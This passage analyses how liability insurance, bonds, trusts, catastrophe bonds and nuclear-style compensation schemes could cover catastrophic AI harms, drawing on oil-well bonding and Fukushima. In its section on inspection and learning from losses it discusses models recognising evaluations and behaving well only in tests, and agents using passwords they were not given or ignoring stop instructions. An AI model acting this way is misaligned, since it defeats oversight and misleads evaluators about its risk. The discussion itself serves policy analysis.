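Whether insurance makes customers more careful also depends on how much of each loss they still bear and how strongly competition pushes insurers to charge too little. Neither factor alone determines the outcome. Cyber insurers kept deductibles high, but most of their customers still had little reason to improve security beyond what insurers asked about in their questionnaires.

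#### What an inspector could verify

An insurer could check many of an AI developer's precautions directly. It could find out who can copy a model's weights, whether dangerous tests run on isolated computers, and whether anyone reads the agents' activity logs. Such checks might have prevented the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, and they don't require an inspector to predict what the model will do.

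Judging the model itself is much harder. An outside evaluator who gets an agent to break into a power company's control system has shown that the agent can do it. If the evaluator fails, the agent may be incapable, or the evaluator may not have found the right instructions or tools.

Even a large number of successful tests can't rule out a very rare failure. If an agent passes n independent tests without failing once, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about

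3 / n

Suppose customers give the agent a million jobs a year, and the insurer wants to be confident that the yearly chance of a disaster is below 1 percent. The chance of disaster on each job would have to be below 1 in 100 million. To establish that, the evaluator would need 300 million tests without a failure.

This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to rate how likely each of a mixture of test and real transcripts was to be a test. The best model rated a test transcript higher than a real one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. More capable models will probably be better at telling them apart.

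If an agent recognized nine tests in ten and always behaved well in those, only one test in ten would be informative, and the evaluator would need 3 billion tests. If it recognized every test, no number would be enough. An insurer that based its premium mainly on test results could give a discount for a model that was good at spotting tests. The insurer would do better to reward containment, which limits the damage whatever the model does.

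#### Learning from losses

Workers' compensation insurers can tell a careful employer from a careless one by counting injuries, but an insurer of AI catastrophes could not judge developers this way. A developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster has an 82 percent chance of going 20 years without one. A precaution that halved the yearly risk would raise that chance to 90 percent. After 20 years without a disaster, the insurer would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the developer had taken the precaution.

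Near misses would help somewhat. If they were ten times as common as disasters, the careless developer would average two in 20 years and the careful one would average one. To learn anything sooner, insurers would need reports of much smaller failures, such as an agent that used a password it had not been given or ignored an instruction to stop.

Developers' lawyers would have good reason to keep those reports from insurers. A developer that expects requests for documents, like those OpenAI received after the July 2026 breach, may write less down. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a rule for cyberattack investigations that could also work here. The law would keep the investigation of an incident confidential whether or not a lawyer ran it, but would require the company to disclose specific technical evidence about what happened. Insurers could then learn from an incident without the company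 having to hand over its experts' frank opinions.

#### The developer's own share of the loss

Insurance could make a rich developer less careful about a disaster it could otherwise pay for. In the first worked example, a precaution costing $20 million a year halved the chance of the $50 billion blackout. This saved an uninsured developer an expected $25 million a year, so the precaution was worth taking. If a developer with $100 billion bought $20 billion of cover at a flat premium, it would have to pay only $30 billion after a blackout. The precaution would then save it an expected $15 million a year, less than the precaution costs, so the developer would stop taking it.

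If the insurer lowered the premium in return for the precaution, the developer would save another $10 million and would take the precaution again. The insurer would have to inspect the developer and price the risk correctly just to restore the care the developer would have taken without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz consider this situation typical.

The $1 trillion disaster, by contrast, would bankrupt this developer with or without a $20 billion policy, so the policy creates almost no moral hazard, and anything the insurer does to prevent the disaster is a gain. That fits Trout's view that insurance is most useful against catastrophes. But the gain is small. A premium discount of $100 million a year would add only a fifth to the $500 million the developer already saves by halving the risk. The discount would therefore change the developer's decision only if the precaution cost between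 $500 million and $600 million a year.

#### Pressure to underprice

Insurers are currently more inclined to avoid AI than to underprice it. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS describes this as regulation "by withdrawal", since insurers are refusing cover instead of setting safety standards. Excluding AI-related damage creates no moral hazard, but it also gives insurers no reason to inspect anyone.

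A legal duty to insure would bring some insurers back, but they might then compete for developers by asking fewer questions, as cyber insurers did. Competition also discourages spending on safety research. If one insurer pays to find a better way of containing agents, a rival can offer the developer, now safer, a lower premium the next year. Trout cites research, including a study of public housing insurers in Switzerland, finding that insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses. A single insurer for frontier AI could demand thorough inspections without fear of losing developers to a more lenient rival.

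## Bonds, collateral and catastrophe bonds

Insurance makes a developer more careful only if the insurer checks the developer's precautions and sets the premium accordingly, and many insurers do neither. Other ways of guaranteeing payment depend less on those checks. A developer can set money aside before anything goes wrong, or pay a bank or a surety to guarantee its debts. Either way, it still pays for its own accidents until its money runs out.

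Full insurance at a fixed premium can remove a developer's reason to take precautions. A surety bond preserves that reason, because a surety that paid the victims would demand the money back from the developer.

Victims also benefit when the money is set aside before the harm occurs. A US government fund pays to clean up oil spills and then bills whoever caused them. *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (Boyd, 2001) cites a study that found the fund had recovered only 19 percent of its spending.

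The table compares five forms of security. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a named party, here the government, if the developer defaults. The prices of bank and surety guarantees are Boyd's figures for environmental obligations. The price of a catastrophe bond is an estimate for AI from *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026).

| Form of security | Who loses money | Who monitors the developer | Yearly cost, as a share of the sum secured | How it can fail |
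|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in trust | The developer | A trustee, who watches only the money | Whatever the cash could have earned elsewhere | The developer pays in too little or too late |
| Letter of credit | The developer, or the bank if the developer is bankrupt | The bank, which looks mainly at finances | About 0.4–1.5% | The bank refuses to renew it |
| Surety bond | The developer, or the surety if the developer is bankrupt | The surety, which looks mainly at finances | About 1–3% | The bond is too small, or no surety will sell one |
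| Minimum capital | The developer | A regulator | The cost of holding the capital | The capital is gone when victims claim it |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Investors, relying on outside auditors | 10–14% | The payout condition doesn't match the harm |

### Cash in trust

A developer can put cash into a trust that an independent trustee manages for the benefit of future victims. The developer can't spend the money or pledge it to lenders, but gets it back if the danger passes without an accident.

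A trust protects money the developer already has but adds none. The developer in the running example would lose its whole $100 billion in the $1 trillion disaster whether or not $20 billion of it was in a trust, so it would still decline the $2 billion precaution.

Victims gain more, because they don't have to share the trust with other creditors. In an earlier hypothetical example, Anthropic failed with $200 billion in cash while victims claimed $1 trillion and suppliers claimed $441 billion. The victims received about $139 billion. If $100 billion of the cash had been in a trust, they would have received about $167 billion, made up of the whole trust and about $67 billion of the remaining cash. The suppliers would have lost the difference, and that risk might lead them to ask about containment before signing another contract.

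A trust does raise the amount at stake when the money comes from someone who would not otherwise owe it. In the earlier example, a technology group put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, and halving the risk of disaster saved the group only $5 million a year. If the law made the parent put $20 billion into a trust before the subsidiary could operate, the group would have $21 billion to lose, and the same precaution would save it $105 million a year.

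Cash is an expensive form of security. If the trust earned 4 percent on government bonds and the developer could have earned 10 percent by investing in its own business, a $20 billion trust would cost the developer $1.2 billion a year. Companies therefore prefer to pay in gradually, and Boyd warns that an accident may happen before the trust is full. Boyd also warns against letting a company keep custody of its own trust, since a regulator then has to make sure the money is still there.

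### Letters of credit and surety bonds

A guarantee from a bank or surety lets the developer keep using its cash. The developer pays a small yearly fee and promises to repay anything the guarantor has to pay out. Letters of credit from banks usually run for a year at a time and renew automatically while the developer's credit is good. A bank may stop renewing when a developer gets into trouble, which is when victims most need the guarantee. A well-drafted letter lets the government collect the money if the developer doesn't find a replacement in time.

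These guarantees add outside money only when the developer can't repay. In the $1 trillion disaster, a surety that had written a $20 billion bond would pay victims $20 billion and probably recover very little from the bankrupt developer. If it had taken $20 billion of the developer's assets as collateral beforehand, it would lose nothing, and the victims would be no better off than with a trust. Sureties seek collateral when they are worried about a customer, but they may not get it. Business Insurance's *Insurers denied $105 million in collateral from Texas oil driller* reports on a failed attempt.

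A surety has some reason to monitor its customer, since it loses money if the customer collapses. But Boyd explains that sureties price bonds mainly on the customer's risk of bankruptcy, usually as a simple percentage of the bond's value, while insurance premiums vary much more with the danger the customer creates. Two developers with the same finances but very different containment would probably pay the same fee. A surety covering frontier AI would have reason to base its fee on containment too, because a disaster could bankrupt its customer. Halving the risk would save the surety an expected $100 million a year on a $20 billion bond, the same as it would save an insurer with a policy of that size. Insurance companies sell many of these bonds, so the amount they could offer one developer is probably limited in much the same way as their insurance coverage.

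### Minimum capital and coal companies' self-bonding

The cheapest way for a rich company to show it can pay is to show its accounts. Many American environmental rules allow this if the company passes tests of its net worth, working capital or credit rating. A parent company that passes can also guarantee a subsidiary. This avoids the fee a bank or surety would charge, but it also means that neither checks the company. The US Coast Guard, which applies such tests to shipowners, has warned that "assets can be dissipated without the Coast Guard's knowledge", according to Boyd.

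Coal mining shows the risk of letting companies guarantee their own obligations. Under federal rules, financially strong mining companies can guarantee the restoration of their own land, which is called self-bonding. Three of the largest American producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 while states were relying on their self-bonds. Peabody and Arch survived and replaced the self-bonds with other security, but for a time the states' only protection was a promise from an insolvent company. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes dozens of "zombie" mines that still scar mountains in Kentucky.

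A corporate guarantee had failed earlier in hard-rock mining, when Galactic Resources went bankrupt and abandoned its duty to restore the Summitville mine in Colorado. The federal Bureau of Land Management stopped accepting such guarantees in 2001.

The tests fail because one event can hurt every company in an industry. When demand for coal fell, several companies' self-bonds became worthless at the same time, just as mines were closing and needed restoration. An AI disaster could have the same effect on AI developers. Anthropic would easily pass a $20 billion capital test today, but if the test were based on its share price, the disaster could destroy the value being measured.

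### The Texas bonding reform

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas, where oil and gas companies often went out of business without plugging their wells. Unplugged wells can leak into groundwater, and the state has to pay to seal them. Texas had required bonds from only some operators since 1991, and in June 2001 its legislature extended the requirement to all operators. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to study the effects of this change.

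The rule took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly operating license. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies could not delay renewal. By February 2003 the rule applied to every company. Boomhower could look for a jump in closures when the rule began and compare the output of companies that already had bonds with that of companies still waiting to renew.

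Many small companies left the industry. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* gives the share of companies that left each year (March to February), grouped by how much they produced.

| Size of company | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
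| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest companies had annual revenue below about $27,000, while those in the largest fifth took in more than $1 million. Across the industry, the rule raised the share of companies leaving by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Companies in the four smaller groups also cut production by about 5 percent when they became bonded. Others transferred their wells. Among the smallest three-fifths of companies, 15.6 percent of leases changed hands in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9 percent in the years around it. For their most productive leases, the shares were 12.8 and 3.9 percent. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production ended, and Boomhower suggests it may have done more harm than good.

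The rule had large environmental benefits. The number of wells that companies leaving the industry abandoned without plugging fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by roughly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

The fall in abandoned wells is the most convincing of these results, because it came once the bonds were in force. Boomhower dates the other two improvements from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before companies had to comply. Companies may have improved early to get a cheaper bond, since sureties looked at their safety records. The blowout figures also cover the whole state, so we can't tell from them which companies improved. With neighboring Louisiana as a comparison, Boomhower's estimate of the fall in blowouts is smaller but still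 large, at 51 percent.

Some companies may have left because bonds were scarce. Supporters of a 2003 Texas bill to undo parts of the reform said many small producers couldn't find bonds at a reasonable price after the September 11 attacks, according to the state's House Research Organization. If they were right, the rule probably drove out some careful companies as well as careless ones.

Much of the improvement came from a change in who ran the wells. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. This made Texas safer because its larger companies had better records. A bonding rule for AI might likewise push small developers to close or to sell their models to large ones. But nobody has shown that large AI developers have better records than small ones, and the July 2026 breach involved one of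 the largest.

### Bonds below the cost of the damage

Texas did not keep its advantage. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that the state had more than 12,000 orphaned wells (wells with no known or solvent owner) in April 2026, up 37 percent from a year earlier. A campaigner quoted in the article blames the sale of aging wells to ever smaller companies.

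The bonds are also far too small. A Texas company with 100 or more wells can cover all of them with one $250,000 bond, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. That is $2,500 a well for a company with 100 wells and $250 a well for a company with 1,000, while plugging a well costs $20,000 to $40,000. The later growth in orphaned wells doesn't contradict Boomhower, who studied the years just after the reform. Even a small bond can screen out companies that no surety trusts, but it covers very little of the cleanup cost if a bonded company fails.

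Federal bonds were also too small. In 2018 they averaged $2,122 a well, while clean-up cost about $71,000, according to figures collected by Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025). The government has since raised its minimum bond to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). Congress has also provided $4.7 billion to clean up old wells. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up the country's unplugged wells at $151.3 billion if the job falls to the government.

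According to Boyd, regulators raised the required bond at the Zortman-Landusky gold mine in Montana from $750 an acre to $37,000 an acre between 1982 and 1998. If the mining company had failed in the early years, its bond would have covered 2 percent of the later estimate of cleanup costs. Mining companies often supply these estimates themselves, and regulators struggle to check them. *Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* finds similar rules failing in Canada and the United Kingdom.

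A bond below the full cost of restoring the land may be enough to make a company finish the job if it also needs further permits, which give it another reason to do the work. This argument is much weaker for a company with one old well and no plans to drill another. It is weaker still for an AI developer that would not survive its first disaster.

Large companies can also shift risk by transferring assets to smaller companies. Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a working paper on wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. The working paper found that large companies transfer low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. An AI developer could similarly sell an aging model to a company with few assets. To prevent this,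 the law could keep the seller's bond in force until the buyer had posted one of the same size.

The amount set for an AI bond would go out of date faster than the amount set for a mining bond, because a developer can double the number of AI agents it runs within a few months. Lawmakers would do better to set a formula that raises the bond as deployment and dangerous capabilities increase than to fix a dollar amount in statute.

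### Whether anyone could supply large bonds

Boyd found that companies had mostly been wrong when they warned that nobody would sell the bonds a new rule required. Companies usually give this warning when they face such a rule. For example, the United States made ships prove they could pay for oil spills, and the premiums came to $70 million in 1996. The highest forecast had been $450 million a year, and some people had predicted a halt in maritime trade. Surety bonds for mines became scarce in the 1980s, and many small coal companies had to put up large amounts of collateral, but Boyd regarded such shortages as short-lived.

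This record is encouraging for small developers and moderate harms, but it provides little evidence about catastrophes. The required cover for an offshore oil facility was between $10 million and $150 million, and a $20 billion AI bond would be more than 130 times the upper figure. Under Boyd's rule that a bond should match the largest realistic cost, the running example would require a $1 trillion bond, which no developer could post. Even in the oil industry, the supply of bonds is disputed. Emerick (2025), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick*, questioned whether surety and insurance markets could provide the larger well bonds proposed in New Mexico.

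Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, pointed out that a company has little private reason to look for hidden dangers in an unprecedented activity. A large bond would give it a reason if the regulator agreed to reduce the bond as evidence of safety came in. The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion tied up at a cost of $1.2 billion a year, would pay a lot for research that released half of that money. But it would also have a reason to publish only the reassuring results, so someone else would have to run the tests.

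In *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy used research on employment to look for weaknesses in environmental bonds. Labor economists had long wondered why employers don't make workers post a bond that they forfeit for shirking. One reason is that most workers can't afford a bond large enough to deter shirking. Another is that a dishonest employer could accuse a good worker of shirking and keep the money.

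Both problems carry over to AI. If a developer has $1 billion, a bond large enough to change its decisions might put it out of business. A government holding a $20 billion bond would be tempted to treat an ambiguous incident as a breach. An independent trustee and a right of appeal would reduce the second problem. The first is harder to solve, because a surety will not cheaply guarantee a bond for a company that could never repay it.

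### Reti and Weil's AI catastrophe bond

Catastrophe bonds pay for damage with investors' money, and the investors can't recover their losses from the developer. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil propose that AI developers issue them too, either voluntarily or because regulators require it for a license.

The developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to sell the bond. The company would invest the investors' money in safe assets, such as government debt. The developer would pay the investors a yearly sum called the coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of the money would go toward paying for the harm. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond ended. The money would be in place from the first day. The developer's lenders could not claim it, and it would remain available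 if the developer went bankrupt.

#### What the bonds would cost and cover

Investors want to earn several times what they expect to lose. If e is the share of the bond that investors expect to lose each year, and m is the extra return they demand for each dollar of expected loss, the coupon is

e + m × e

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which leads to a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. The multiple is high because nobody has modeled these risks well. They think it plausible that a leading developer would pay about $10 million a year. Five developers would then pay $50 million a year, enough to support $500 million of bonds at 10 percent or about $357 million at 14 percent.

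Even the upper figure would pay for only 1 percent of the $50 billion blackout and 0.05 percent of the $1 trillion disaster. Divided equally, it would give each developer $100 million of cover, a third of what OpenAI reportedly has in ordinary insurance. Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

If the developer in the running example issued a $500 million bond, investors would lose all of their principal in the $1 trillion disaster. With a 1 percent risk, the coupon would be 5 to 7 percent, or $25 million to $35 million a year. Taking the precaution would halve the coupon, saving the developer $12.5 million to $17.5 million a year, but the precaution costs $2 billion.

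The saving is still five to seven times what an insurer charging a fair premium would offer on the same cover, because bond investors charge much more for each unit of risk. The precaution would pay for itself once the developer had $43 billion to $60 billion of catastrophe bonds, compared with about $300 billion of fairly priced insurance. Even $43 billion is more than eight times the largest market that Reti and Weil foresee. The coupon would start at about $3 billion a year, which equals the agent's entire annual earnings.

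#### The safety index

These savings depend on investors finding out that the developer has become safer. Reti and Weil propose that an independent body publish a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would score each developer's safety practices much as a credit rating scores a borrower. The coupon would have a fixed part and a surcharge that depended on the score. Developers would have to publish more about their risks and accept outside audits. Organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior, already do some of the work an index would need.

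The comparison with credit ratings is awkward for Weil, who later cited the rating agencies of 2008 as a warning against letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. An index could fail the same way unless someone other than the developers picked the auditors. Its scores would also be less reliable for models that recognize tests and behave well in them. Investors have a strong interest in accurate scores, but they would have to rely on specialists who lose nothing when a bond pays out. Reti runs Exona Lab, which measures AI risk and might profit from a market that needed such scores.

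Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, since it would suggest AI is riskier than developers and regulators had assumed. But a sale could also fail simply because investors didn't trust the index or understand the terms.

#### What would trigger a payout

The developer and investors would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a catastrophe. Reti and Weil discuss three ways to define one.

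A bond could pay when a court awards damages above a set amount. This ties the payout to actual liability, but victims might wait years for a verdict. Catastrophe bonds typically last three to five years, so the contract would have to keep investors' money locked up until the lawsuits ended, and investors would want a higher return for that.

A bond could instead pay when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission. Victims could then get money within weeks, but it is hard to find a measurement that matches the harm. If the bond paid whenever an agent broke into another company's computers, the July 2026 breach would probably have triggered it, and investors would have lost their money over a modest incident. A bond that paid only when an agent acted without instructions might not cover a blackout that began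 with a customer's careless instruction.

The World Bank sold bonds in 2017 to pay for fighting pandemics. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that began the following year and killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because too few people had died in a second country. A trigger based on the resources an AI system controls would be harder to apply, because there is no agreed way to count those resources, as there is for Ebola deaths, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

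The third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. Victims would not have to prove which developer was responsible, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused. A careful developer's bond could also pay out because of a careless rival, which would weaken developers' incentive to be careful.

Reti and Weil suggest combining the methods. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would stop the developer or investors from withdrawing the money during the lawsuits, though victims would still have to wait.

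Commenters on the proposal found other gaps. One asked what would happen if an AI system tricked a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers worked together. Another thought the worst catastrophes would leave no courts to rule on a claim, which is true of human extinction but not of the $50 billion blackout.

Nobody represents the victims when a developer and investors negotiate a catastrophe bond's trigger, the condition under which it pays out. Investors prefer a trigger that is hard to meet, because they are then less likely to lose their money. A developer required by law to issue bonds would also prefer one, because the coupon would be lower. The two sides could therefore satisfy the mandate with bonds that would almost never pay out, so any law requiring catastrophe bonds would have to define the trigger.

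#### Investors' other AI holdings

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. But Reti and Weil expect that an AI catastrophe serious enough to trigger a payout would also bring down the price of AI shares, so investors would lose on the bond just when their other holdings were falling.

Investors would want a higher return for this. If the multiple rose from 6 to 10, the coupon on a bond with a 2 percent expected loss would be 22 percent, and the five developers' $50 million would pay for only about $227 million of cover.

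Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. A fund that held AI catastrophe bonds would lose less in a disaster if it also owned options that gained value when those shares fell. This should work for a few hundred million dollars of bonds, since the market in technology shares is very large. But the options cost money every year, so the fund would need a higher coupon. The hedge would also fail if a catastrophe triggered the bonds without causing a crash, for instance because investors blamed one developer and bought its rivals' shares.

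The special purpose vehicle would still have its $500 million in government debt on the day AI shares crashed, so the crash would not reduce the money available to victims. The assets of a developer relying on minimum capital would be losing value at the same time.

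## Losses too large for private insurers

Catastrophe bonds might supply a few hundred million dollars after an AI disaster. Liability insurers could supply more, but in 2026 many of them were preparing to cover less AI risk. For larger losses, most proposals copy arrangements governments made for nuclear power and terrorism, in which the industry pays part of the cost and the public may pay much of the rest.

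### What insurers cover now

Most American businesses buy general liability policies whose standard wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026 insurers could begin adding ISO clauses that exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. The second removes only the defamation-type claims, and the third removes only injuries and damage from the insured's products and finished work.

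More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, according to CSIS, and regulators have approved most of the requests. AIG obtained permission but says it has no current plans to use it. W.R. Berkley's proposed clause is much broader than ISO's. It would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

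Business insurance had large gaps in its cover for AI risks even before these clauses. CSIS describes a table, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon, of 14 kinds of AI risk and eight kinds of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, nine have limited cover and 13 are covered. The risks that insurers still cover include physical injury and property damage from faulty AI, which ISO's broadest clause would exclude.

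Frontier developers need far more cover than an ordinary business and have trouble getting it. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, but another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the whole sum (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Semafor reports that Anthropic will pay part of the settlement from its own funds.

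Some developers have therefore considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money for claims (EconoFact). OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly also looked at captive insurers. Neither method adds much outside money to compensate victims.

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It said insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), and that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But brokers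 who try to buy this cover say much the same. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models.

A few insurers now specialize in AI. They sell mostly to businesses that use AI, and their limits are small compared with a catastrophe.

| Cover | Limit | Share of the $50 billion blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | $25 million | 0.05% |
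| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | $50 million | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's reported policy | $300 million | 0.6% |
| Trout's estimate of the most that private insurers could offer one developer | $20 billion | 40% |

This market may grow. According to CSIS, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They said existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They are probably right about losses such as those from a chatbot misquoting a price. Their argument is less convincing for catastrophes, since after more than two decades cyber insurers still sell nothing close to $50 billion of cover to one company. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others describes a severe AI event that causes about $100 billion of direct losses,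 according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. That is more than twice what insurers lost in the September 11 attacks, after which many stopped covering terrorism.

### Why correlated losses defeat pooling

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, tested generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for an insurable risk. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including maximum possible loss and information asymmetry (customers know much more about their own AI use than insurers do). CSIS describes the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another. Either would be hard to estimate. Losses from AI systems that confidently produced false content range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada paid over a chatbot's mistake, to claims of more than $100 million.

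The maximum loss is the hardest problem to fix, because it comes from many customers relying on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 million through an AI failure. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims typically vary from that figure by only about $10 million (the standard deviation), so an insurer with $130 million can pay its claims in nearly every year.

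Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and a single fault would hit them all. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. If σ is the standard deviation of one customer's loss, n is the number of customers and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation of the average loss per customer is

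σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

By adding customers, an insurer can make the standard deviation of the average loss per customer as small as it likes if losses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but can never reduce it below σ√ρ if ρ is above zero, where σ is the standard deviation of a single customer's loss. A correlation of 0.05 would raise the typical variation in the example from $10 million to about $223 million.

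The insurer could still sell the cover if it held $10 billion in reserve. If investors demanded 8 percent a year, on top of what the reserve earned, for putting that money at risk, the insurer would have to collect $800 million a year for them and $100 million for expected claims. Premiums would be nine times expected losses, and most customers would go without cover.

Reinsurance doesn't solve this, because the reinsurer would face the same $10 billion bill. A government, by contrast, can promise to pay without holding the money in advance, because it can borrow after the disaster and repay the debt from taxes over decades.

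### The Price-Anderson Act

American electricity companies in the 1950s were unwilling to build nuclear reactors while an accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not sell them enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers at first provided $60 million for each plant, and the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry. After an accident today, compensation would come in four steps.

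1. The plant's own insurer pays the first $500 million. Every site with a large reactor must carry this much cover.
2. If claims exceed that, the operator of every large reactor in the country pays a retrospective charge, a bill that arises only after an accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, plus another 5 percent if the money runs short. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in any one year. With about 95 reactors, the charges can raise almost $15.8 billion.
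3. Liability then stops, at about $16.3 billion for the whole accident. Neither the operator nor its suppliers owe any more.
4. Congress reviews the accident and decides whether and how to compensate the remaining victims. The Act commits it to seek "full and prompt compensation", but names no sum and gives victims no right to one.

In 1957, the federal government backed the private layers of nuclear insurance, which is how CSIS describes its role. For today's commercial reactors, it has promised only that Congress will act if losses exceed those layers. A later Congress could tax the industry, borrow the money or pay less than victims need.

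The Act also makes it easier for victims to win compensation. After a serious accident, operators give up the defense that they were careful, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The same insurance covers anyone found liable, so victims can collect without first working out whether the operator or a supplier was at fault.

Nobody has ever had to pay the retrospective charge. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. The charge may still have affected safety, since it gives each operator a reason to worry about other operators' reactors. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-run inspection body. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the removal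 of the company's two top executives. Operators also feared new regulation and a public backlash, so the shared charge was only part of the reason they policed one another.

An AI version would have far fewer contributors. To raise $15.8 billion from five frontier developers, the government would need to charge each about $3.2 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash. However, the full nuclear limit would cover only about a third of the $50 billion blackout and 1.6 percent of the $1 trillion disaster. European limits are lower. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability and its supplement combine at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states jointly, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

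CSIS also warns that officials would find it harder to recognize an AI accident than a nuclear one. Reactors are in known places, and a single agency regulates them. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries, and lawyers would argue about which losses it had caused. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

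### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japan's 1961 nuclear compensation law makes the operator alone liable, without proof of fault and without a cap. Before the Fukushima accident, operators also had to arrange ¥120 billion of cover for each large site.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Private insurance excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so a government indemnity scheme paid the ¥120 billion. By late 2023 the government's estimate of the total cost, including compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors, had reached ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $160 billion. A year before the accident, TEPCO's net assets were about ¥2.5 trillion, little more than a tenth of what it would owe. That is nearly the same proportion as for the developer in the running example.

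The government chose to keep TEPCO out of bankruptcy. It created a public body to supply the company with money for claims, and in 2012 it took majority control in return for ¥1 trillion. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators are repaying the money for claims over decades, and electricity customers contribute through their bills. Victims have received far more than TEPCO alone could have paid. Its shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares, and its bondholders lost nothing.

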